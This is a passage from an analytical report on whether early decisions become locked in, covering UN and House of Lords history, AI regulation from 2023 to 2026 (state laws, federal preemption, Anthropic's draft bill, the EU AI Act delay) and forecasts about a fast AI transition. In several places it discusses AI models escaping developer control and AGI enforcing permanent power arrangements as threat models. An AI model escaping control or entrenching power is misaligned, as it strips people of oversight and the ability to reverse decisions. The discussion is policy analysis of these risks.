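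In October 1971 the Assembly rejected a motion to apply the two-thirds rule again, by 59 votes to 55. It then passed Resolution 2758 by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognized the representatives of the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representatives and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the president in Taipei. The 76 votes in favor were more than two thirds of the 111 cast for or against, so the resolution would also have passed under the stricter rule.

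Beijing's supporters didn't need to amend the Charter, because China was already listed as a permanent member. They only had to settle who represented it. The Assembly could do that without the consent of any permanent member, so Taipei couldn't use its Security Council veto to stop it. If Beijing had asked for a sixth permanent seat, Taipei and Washington could each have blocked the Charter amendment by refusing to ratify it.

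China was poor in 1971, so wealth had little to do with Beijing winning the country's UN seat from Taipei that year. Beijing gained votes because dozens of newly independent African and Asian countries had joined the UN and several Western governments had changed their position. In July 1971, President Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, which made it harder for American diplomats to hold the remaining votes for Taipei. China's size and its nuclear weapons, first tested in 1964, were also reasons to want its government inside the UN.

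The IMF and the World Bank took another nine years to recognize the People's Republic. Once it had the permanent seat, the People's Republic could use the same Charter rules against later claimants, including Japan.

### The House of Lords gives up its veto

Before 1911, Britain's House of Lords could reject any bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. Most of its members had inherited their seats, and the Conservatives had a large and permanent majority there. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 had extended the vote to about six in ten adult men, but the Liberals could win an election and still be unable to pass their laws.

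In November 1909 the House of Lords voted 350 to 75 to reject the Liberal government's budget, which taxed land and high incomes to pay for pensions and warships. By long custom the Lords did not block budgets. The Liberals called an election, lost their majority, and stayed in office with the support of Irish nationalists and the Labour Party. The Irish members wanted self-government for Ireland, which the Lords had blocked in 1893, so they insisted on ending the Lords' veto.

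A bill to limit the power of the House of Lords needed the Lords' agreement, but the king could create new peers to outvote the existing ones. In November 1910 George V privately promised the prime minister that he would create as many as it took, probably several hundred, if the Liberals won another election. They won, and on 10 August 1911 the Lords passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. Some Conservative peers voted for it because, if the Lords had refused, hundreds of new Liberal peers would have passed that bill and every later one as well. The Lords had been protected by a default, that the old rule stayed in place if they voted no, and the king's promise removed it.

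It is hard to credit wealth with the change. Industrial fortunes had grown up alongside the old landed ones, but many successful manufacturers had become Conservatives or accepted peerages. People who grow rich later can recover lost ground by joining the early group one at a time, but this tends to leave the rule as it was. The Liberals and their allies won with votes in the Commons, two elections and the help of a king who could add peers to the House of Lords, which was resisting the change.

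The 1911 Act left the Lords a power to delay. Budget bills could become law without their consent after a month, and most other bills could once the Commons had passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The bill for Irish self-government, introduced in April 1912, therefore became law only in September 1914. By then the First World War had begun, and Parliament suspended the law at once, so it never took effect. The Irish party had won the constitutional fight but did not get self-government, largely because of the two years' delay. In 1949 a Labour government used the 1911 Act to cut the delay to one year against the Lords' wishes.

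### Where the cases differ

| Early decision | If nobody acts | Needed for a change | Who could veto it | Way around | What the late group got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Council seats | The same five stay | Two thirds of UN members | Each of the five | None with the same legal authority | Elected terms |
| Nuclear cut-off date | The date stays | A majority of treaty members | Five nuclear states and the agency's board members | Stay outside the treaty | Most civilian nuclear trade |
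| IMF votes | Shares stay | 85% of votes | United States | Lend through another institution | A small increase and a senior post |
| China's votes in development banks | Shares stay | Agreement of existing shareholders | Varies by bank | Found a new bank | 26.4% of votes in the new one |
| Taipei in China's UN seat | Taipei stays | A majority, or two thirds if the Assembly so decided | Nobody | None needed | The whole seat |
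| Lords' veto | The veto stays | A majority in both houses | The Lords | The king could create peers | A veto reduced to a delay |

The default favoured the early group every time, so it can't explain why some decisions held and others didn't. The size of the required majority also explains less than one might expect. The G4 and the supporters of Beijing faced the same Assembly and, for most of the 1960s, much the same two-thirds threshold. Beijing's supporters could win by persuading enough countries, but the G4 would also have to persuade all five permanent members, each of which would be giving up part of what made its own seat valuable. Giving China's seat to Beijing, by contrast, left the other four permanent members with the same seats they had before.

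In the cases where the early decision gave way, the late group either used a procedure that didn't need its opponents' consent or got help from someone who could override them. China used such a procedure twice, first through the Assembly's right to decide who represents a member and later by founding a new bank. The Liberals got help from the king. A rich late group can create its own alternative, as China did with the bank, if the thing at stake is mostly money. A rival Security Council would be cheap to set up, but its decisions wouldn't bind anyone who hadn't joined.

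No group at rough parity in these cases clearly recovered most of its loss without giving up much. The new bank comes closest. Beijing recovered the whole seat in 1971, but long before it was rich, and the Liberals won through elections. India recovered most of the trade it had lost in the cut-off, but only after 34 years and in exchange for inspections.

### Famous cases and quiet bargains

Historians and diplomats remember these disputes because they were long and bitter or ended dramatically. A late group that got what it wanted after a few months of quiet talks would leave much less of a record, and so would one that saw no chance and never asked. Six cases chosen with the outcomes already known can show how a reversal happens, but measuring how often it happens takes a sample like Freitas-Groff's hundreds of close referendums.

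Judging the late groups only by the unchanged rules also understates their success. Japan failed to get a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but it won twelve two-year terms there, more than any other country. It also gained the second-largest vote at the IMF and a place in the G7 group of rich democracies, and the United States had promised to defend it. A Japanese government might reasonably have preferred to use its limited influence in Washington on trade or security. A permanent seat would have been worth having, but nobody can say how much Japan lost by not having one, or how much of that loss it made up elsewhere.

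The latecomers were also divided. Italy pays 2.81% of the UN budget, more than Russia, and has spent two decades helping to block Germany from getting a permanent seat. If Germany, Japan, India, Italy and Pakistan had agreed on one plan, they would at least have learned whether the permanent members would veto it. A better test would be to take every international organization founded between, say, 1944 and 1970, list the members whose share of world output later doubled, and record what each asked for, including those that asked for nothing.

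## Early AI policy decisions from 2023 to 2026 and whether they held

Governments began writing rules for the most capable AI models in 2023, so this record covers three years, compared with a century for the state referendums. For each decision, it helps to ask who proposed it, what would happen if nobody acted, how hard it was to reopen, and whether people with more resources later changed it.

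### An executive order that a successor could cancel

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so Biden could both propose the policy and adopt it alone. The order would stay in force until a president withdrew it.

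Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the order's reporting rule but hadn't finished it. Biden could issue the order quickly because he needed nobody else's approval, and Trump could revoke it for the same reason. Wealthy technology investors had backed Trump, but his power to cancel the order came from winning the presidency, and he would have had it even with less wealthy backers.

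State legislators copied the 10^26-operation training threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI into their own bills. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold now determines which models fall under the AI safety laws of California and New York.

### How California's law became New York's

New York's legislature passed its AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. California's governor signed a similar bill, SB 53, on 29 September, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was still considering hers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened the California bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it became law.

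In December, New York Governor Hochul offered to sign the state's AI safety bill if the legislature amended it, and the amendments replaced much of its text with California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describe the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares that version with California's law and with the bill New York's legislature first passed.

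| | New York's bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of disaster the law is about | 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
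| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat offences |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

New York kept its short deadline for reports and a higher fine for repeat offenders, but adopted California's rule on the other points in the table. Although New York's legislature voted first, California had more influence on these points because it had a finished law for others to copy.

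California's earlier law may not have caused the resemblance, since Hochul was hearing from many of the same companies and might have asked for a milder bill anyway. But a law that another large state had just adopted gave her a ready alternative to the legislature's text, and companies that already had to comply with that law had an obvious reason to prefer the same terms again. Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because all rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

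Any of the three states can still go further by passing an ordinary law. Gov. Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office that would oversee such a rule got its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before companies had to register with it.

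### The contest over who may make the rules

State AI laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides (pre-empts) them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Some of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

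That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then. EPIC argues that no president or agency can cancel a state law. If it is right, opponents of state AI laws need Congress to override them, and the laws stand unless it does.

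Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next serious attempt in June 2026. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act.

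Supporters of pre-emption had first asked for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and offered no federal safety rules. They now asked for three years and offered audits. The freeze would end after that period unless Congress voted to extend it.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds mirror California's, as Stanciuc (2026) points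 out in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and New York had already copied them.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court's approval to block anything, and no other agency could have suspended a model. Outside evaluators would have checked the companies' models and reported any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could have paid its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

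*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports safety groups' objections to the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it on the market. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin thought would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

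For later groups, the draft's worst feature may be how hard it would make the rules to strengthen, however strict they are at first. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws gone as well, Hashim argues, only Congress could strengthen the rules. If sixty senators pass a mild law in 2027 and fifty-eight want a stricter one in 2029, a filibuster can keep the mild law in place. Today, supporters of a stricter law could at least try to pass one in California, New York or Illinois.

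Anthropic gives a different account. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that congressional offices had wanted to see its published proposals as legislation, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to become law. Cimino also called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in how it handles companies' security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

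A company can't introduce a bill, but it can give legislators a finished text to start from, and Mowshowitz objects to the draft partly because it could serve as an anchor. The advantage was fragile in this case, since critics with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's money obtained a promise to rewrite part of the text within days of the leak. They might not have had that chance if the draft had stayed private until a committee adopted it.

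None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump can still veto any federal standard that Congress passes.

### Europe moves its own deadline

The European Union's AI Act was much harder to reverse than an executive order. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it became law in 2024 after long negotiations between the European Parliament and the member governments. Duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Duties for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts, were due to start a year later. Changing either date required a new proposal from the Commission,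 a vote in Parliament and the agreement of most member governments.

Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write these by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay itself.

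If lawmakers had failed to agree on the delay, the duties would have started on time without most of the standards. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the pressure this created when talks overran in April 2026. Oregon's school officials got their budgets passed in much the same way, because rejecting a budget meant closing the school. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

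The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the job and credit systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Commission had wanted them to start once standards and other guidance were ready, which would have given it a good deal of control over the timing. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The duties could therefore again be due to start before the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had finished one of the standards, and a further delay would need another law.

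Postponement also helps companies that are already selling. Under the European Union's official text, a company that has lawfully sold or put into use even one unit of a type of high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. Moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 gives companies sixteen more months to qualify. A rival that launches a similar product in 2028 will have to meet requirements that don't apply to the older product, however much money the rival has. This is a small, real case of priority by date, like the grid connection that depends on when a company applies.

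Reopening the law let other groups change it too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI, which business had found burdensome, but also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Opponents of the high-risk rules did not get them removed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

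Money helped the campaign for delay, but even supporters of the Act had a reason to vote for the delay, because the standards weren't ready. Nobody can tell from the vote how much of the delay the companies would have won with the standards in place.

### Places in orbit

International rules on satellite radio frequencies work much like the grid queue. A network that files first generally has priority, and later networks have to avoid interfering with it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

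Regulators have limited how long an early filing can keep others out. Since 2019, a company that files for a large satellite constellation has had to launch a tenth of it within two years after an initial seven-year period ends, half within five years and all of it within seven, or lose the rights to some of the rest. The US regulator protects older systems from newer ones only until ten years after it grants the first licence in the newer group. A late company can wait for these limits to take effect or buy an older company's rights, as SpaceX did in September 2025 when it agreed to pay EchoStar about $17 billion for radio frequencies.

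Filing first may matter less for orbital data centres than for internet satellites, because the data centres can send much of their traffic by laser, which the international radio rules don't cover. A crowded orbit would be a harder problem, because an operator with a hundred thousand satellites already there would benefit even if it hadn't filed first.

### Does being first in the market mean being first in politics?

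In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) presents a theory of regulation as a race, in which early companies could shape the rules that everyone else must follow. Governments learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it. But use also makes the industry bigger, which gives it more money, employees and political allies. By the time officials know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to pass them.

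In Callander's account of competition among the companies, those that enter the market first also gain political influence first. If a later company threatens to overtake them with a different technology, the early companies can lobby for standards that suit their own. Later companies foresee this and stay close to the established approach, so that nobody can use a standard against them. The industry can end up committed to whatever its first companies happened to try, even if a better approach existed. Callander regards this as pure waste, whereas customers get some benefit when companies stick with an approach because they have learned to do it well.

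*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) argues that private companies built the foundations of modern AI before governments had considered how to govern it, whereas the internet's basic protocols came out of publicly funded research. In this report's terms, the companies set the default, and no legislature voted on it. Kim also gives the counterexample of genetically modified crops, which governments didn't develop. In the 1990s, governments still decided which of these crops could enter the food supply and who had to prove that they were safe.

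Almost everything described above happened after Callander finished the chapter in April 2025, so it tests the theory more fairly than the events the theory was built to explain. Support for the first part, about the race, is mixed. Lobbying weakened California's bill, and European companies got their delay. But while AI companies became much richer between 2025 and 2026, three states passed safety laws and the Senate rejected a ban on state laws almost unanimously. Hashim reports that a summer of incidents with AI systems made safety a more pressing political issue. Callander lists both money and public sympathy as sources of an industry's power, and AI companies seem to have been losing public sympathy while they grew richer.

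There is less support for the claim about latecomers. California's and New York's laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a new competitor starts with lighter duties than the established companies. The laws also cover only models trained with a large amount of computation. This favors new approaches, because a company that matched the leaders with far less computation would fall outside the laws. Anthropic, whose draft caused such trouble in October, was itself not first in the market. It released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

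Europe's grace period fits the theory better, because it favours existing products and discourages changes to their design. Technical standards may also fit it, since companies help to write them and few outsiders follow the work. But it's too early to say whom the European standards will favour, because so few are finished.

One of Callander's remedies is to give an independent agency authority over AI early, because a Senate minority can then stop the industry's allies from weakening the agency. The sixty-vote threshold that gives the minority this power would also protect a law that the industry wrote. Callander's remedy and Anthropic's draft both rely on Congress being slow to reverse laws, so it matters a great deal which is adopted first.

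### Three years at ordinary political speed

| Decision | Who proposed it | If nobody acts | Needed for a change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | The president | The order stays | A president's signature | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators | The law stays | A new state law or an act of Congress | In force since January 2026 |
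| New York's RAISE Act | State legislators, then the governor | The law stays | A new state law or an act of Congress | Rewritten; starts in January 2027 |
| EU deadline for high-risk systems | The Commission | Duties start on the set date | A new EU law | Sixteen months later for some systems, a year for others |
| States' freedom to pass AI laws | Nobody; it is the starting point | States keep it | An act of Congress | Intact, despite repeated attempts |

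The decision that was easiest to make was also the first to be reversed, while California's law, which needed a legislature and a governor, is still in force. The EU deadline is an exception to this pattern. It had more legal protection than anything else in the table, but lawmakers moved it because even people who liked the law no longer wanted to keep the original date. A late group that can't make a rule easier to change may do better by making it look unworkable, or by waiting until it does.

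Governments made these decisions at a normal pace. The EU took eight months to change two dates. In New York, companies will have had a year and a half between the legislature's first vote and the law taking effect. Opponents of the federal ban on state laws had weeks to organize between the House and Senate votes, which was enough. These reversals show what groups can do when a decision stays open for months and the technology changes little in that time. They are weak evidence about a transition in which circumstances change before the second vote.

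These cases also provide little evidence about parity, because none of those seeking changes had started poor and caught up. A new president cancelled Biden's order, a governor rewrote New York's bill, and the companies that wanted a delay in Europe were already rich when the AI Act passed. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 will have the money, and perhaps a reason, to contest definitions that others negotiated in 2025. The result would be better evidence than anything in the record so far.

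## Arguments and forecasts about a fast AI transition

Since 2023, opponents of an AI policy decision have usually had weeks or months to respond. A fast transition could give them less time if lasting decisions speed up more than the work of catching up and contesting them. Nobody has seen such a transition, so the evidence consists of arguments, simulations and forecasts.

### A century of change in a decade

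MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas they estimated in early 2025 that AI's total effort was growing 25-fold a year. By their estimate, the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could do ten times as much work as the year before.

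Suppose people do 100 units of research and AI does 1, and that human research grows 4% a year while AI research grows 25-fold. After two years, people do 108 units and AI does 625. Technology wouldn't advance in proportion, because fields such as drug development and particle physics need slow or expensive experiments, but mathematics and computer science could move much faster.

To show what this might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. Japan would have overtaken the Soviet Union as a contributor to the UN budget four years after the Charter instead of 41, and presumably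 would still have no permanent seat on the Security Council.

If a century of technological change happened in a decade, people still couldn't think or learn ten times as fast, and elections would still come on fixed dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest comparing this to a century of change at the ordinary pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, believed that the American government would have made a quite different and riskier decision if it had faced a 24-hour deadline.

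This unevenness puts a late group that depends on slow procedures at a disadvantage. An early group may only need to sign contracts and start building, while its rivals have to win an election or negotiate a treaty to stop it.

### Windows that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities will be gone by the time AI is clever enough to solve most problems. They are partly answering people who think that most problems can wait until then, and they agree that some can, such as finding new drugs.

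Later wealth may not reverse early decisions, partly because those decisions set precedents. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

Time lags can also make early decisions hard to reverse. Treaties take years to negotiate, and presidents and chief executives usually serve for several years. If the main decisions all fall within four years, an election just before that period could matter more than any later one.

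An early leader can also claim resources without a vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up rare minerals and the best power station sites before others see their value, file huge numbers of patents, or build solar farms at sea or in space where the law is unclear. A rival that later became as rich would find the best sites taken.

Some groups will lose influence they have now. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for a company they distrust, but only until AI can do their jobs. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives a similar example. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply chips or chipmaking equipment that others can't quickly replace, so they will have substantial bargaining power early in the transition. If they expect to lose that power, they would do better to trade it now for a formal say in later decisions.

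### A bargain that depends on not knowing who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal between the United States and China. Each country would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The two writers argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them.

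Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning everything and the weaker side has a 20% chance. Suppose each values a share at the square root of its percentage, so that 100% is worth 10, 80% is worth 8.9 and 20% is worth 4.5. Gambling is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the stronger side and 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the weaker side. An agreement to split everything 80 to 20, whoever wins, is worth 8.9 to the stronger side and 4.5 to the weaker side, so both prefer it.

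The deal depends on groups valuing the first part of a fortune more than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely because advanced AI could make even a modest share enormously valuable. A group that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount, perhaps because it wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible, would gain nothing from the certainty the deal offers.

The commitment problem arises again here, because once one side has won, it no longer wants the deal. If the stronger side won, keeping its promise would lower its payoff from 10 to 8.9. The weaker side would be even more tempted to break its promise if it won, because it would have to hand over 80% and its payoff would fall from 10 to 4.5.

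The bargaining terms also get worse for the weaker side before the contest ends. At odds of 80 to 20, the stronger side would give up as much as 36% to avoid the gamble, but at 95 to 5 it would give up at most 10%, and at 99 to 1 only 2%. A group that expects to fall behind should therefore bargain before its rival becomes confident of winning.

AI might make such promises easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties under which two countries verifiably build their automated armed forces to obey the agreement. AI negotiators could also show each other secret information, then report only the deal they reached and forget everything else. A late group could then rely on a promise of yearly compensation, which it could not do in most models of reversal. But the same technology could make a bad agreement last indefinitely, even if both sides later regretted it.

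Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses a dilemma about when to make lasting agreements. Many people want to wait until everyone understands the situation better, but some deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. People may therefore have to make those deals before they have had time to think seriously.

### Rules that AI enforces

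The concept of lock-in bears on how long an early decision could last if AI enforced it. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Lock-in still allows change. If one country came to dominate the world, for example, its government might change many times, but its victory could still rule out many futures.

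MacAskill illustrates Finnveden and colleagues' argument by imagining a world power that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge, or builds every police and military system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in a dispute. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. As later AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

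Late groups in the past have waited for officials to retire, won them over, or added enough new members to outvote them, as the king threatened to do in the House of Lords, but none of these methods would work on an AGI that enforces a constitution. However, the AGI would also enforce the constitution's amendment rules, so a late group that met the threshold could still change the constitution. The argument also depends on people being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, and on the original text leading to sensible decisions in situations its authors never imagined.

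A group doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The first step might look reasonable, since the same surveillance protects people from new biological weapons and the government from its opponents.

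Longer terms alone aren't enough to keep the leaders in power permanently. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every term. They have about a one in three chance of surviving ten terms, which is more than ten thousand years, but they almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk also halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. The late group's best opportunity is then in the first ten years, which carry about half of the total risk to the leaders.

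A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked what would happen if several groups with conflicting values fought. MacAskill writes in the essay that each group might keep what it already had if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. He thinks this is plausible for other star systems. If governments auctioned those systems, whoever was richest at the time could buy the most, and a group that became equally rich a year later could buy them only if the owners were willing to sell.

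### A simple model of missed decisions

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows why the speed of lasting decisions matters. Suppose people make these decisions at an even rate over T years, and a late group takes t years to reach parity, where t is no more than T. By then others have settled a fraction t/T of the decisions. If the late group can reopen a share r of those, it has an equal say on this fraction of all the decisions:

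1 − (1 − r)t/T

Suppose the late group misses the first 3 years of decisions (t = 3) and can later reopen 30% of those it missed (r = 0.3). If the decisions are spread evenly over 30 years, it misses 10% of them and ends up with an equal say on 93%. If they are spread evenly over 4 years, it misses 75% and ends up with an equal say on 48%. The group's wealth and its ability to reopen decisions are the same in both cases.

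An r of 0.3 is close to the share of lost ground that losing campaigns later recovered in the state referendums Freitas-Groff studied, but nobody knows what r would be in a fast transition. The model also counts a reopened decision as a complete success, although the late group might have to pay heavily for it.

Decisions also differ in importance. If the early ones set the rules for the rest, 48% is too high. It may be too low if the most important decisions come last. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technologies that reshape people's preferences to arrive late, and other star systems would presumably be divided up late too. If only 30% of what matters were settled in the first three of the four years, the late group would have an equal say on 79% of decisions, weighted by importance.

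### Would AI help latecomers as well?

A sceptic can reply that, besides speeding up decisions, AI may help the late group catch up sooner, which lowers t, or make old decisions easier to reopen, which raises r. If t shrank in the same proportion as T, from 3 years to about five months, the late group would again have an equal say on 93% of decisions. If t stayed at 3 years, the group would have to reopen 91% of the decisions it missed to reach the same share.

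Smaller improvements would also help a lot, especially together.

| Years to parity (t) | Share reopened (r) | Equal say if T = 30 | Equal say if T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 90% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 93% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 97% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 96% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 98% | 85% |

The time to parity might well fall, since a late group could use AI to write software, run a company and copy a rival's products faster. It might even steal a rival's models. But chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres take 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to figures cited in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. Unless AI greatly shortens these times, three years to parity is already quick for a group that has to build its own facilities.

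The effect on r is harder to predict. Freitas-Groff thought old referendum results lasted mainly because people stopped paying attention, and AI agents could monitor thousands of old decisions with little effort and draft proposals to change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI brokers to find deals that people would otherwise miss. But the early group could use AI to defend its decisions, and a committee could still refuse to schedule a well-drafted proposal. If AI also enforced the old rules, r could fall. With r at 0.1, the late group would have an equal say on only 33% of the decisions in a four-year transition.

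The sceptic can also doubt that T would shrink so much. Parliaments and courts will probably still work at human speed for some time, and the EU took eight months just to move two dates. This is a good argument about decisions that require a vote, but companies would keep building while parliaments debated, and whatever they built could become the default. A slower parliament would face more of these defaults by the time it voted.

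### Whether latecomers catch up at all

In the cases discussed so far, the late group always reaches parity. In a report, Sytsma examines whether it would do so, using a model of two economies that compete over AGI. The leader may have better AI, use AI more widely and own more computing hardware. Imitation shrinks these gaps, but they can also reinforce one another. Widespread use of AI produces data that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely.

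For example, suppose the leader's advantages in quality and in use start out equal, and imitation removes 20% of each gap every year. (Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms.) If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year and the follower gradually catches up. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year and the follower never catches up. The leader can also pull ahead by spending its extra income on hardware, or because better AI directly speeds up AI research, a process called an intelligence explosion. The intelligence explosion has the strongest effect in the simulations.

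Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, drawing the strength of each effect at random from a wide range. The leader began with an advantage that lasted between three months and two years before fading. The follower was on course to catch up in 20% to 24% of the simulations, depending on the length of this head start and how fast investment adjusted. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

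These percentages depend on the ranges from which the simulations drew, so they aren't probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as forecasts. Better AI widened its own lead in 96% of the cases that reached a hundredfold gap, but this was true by assumption in five eighths of the range. The top of the range depends on a guess that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed despite imitation. The model also includes only two economies, without allies, and assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour.

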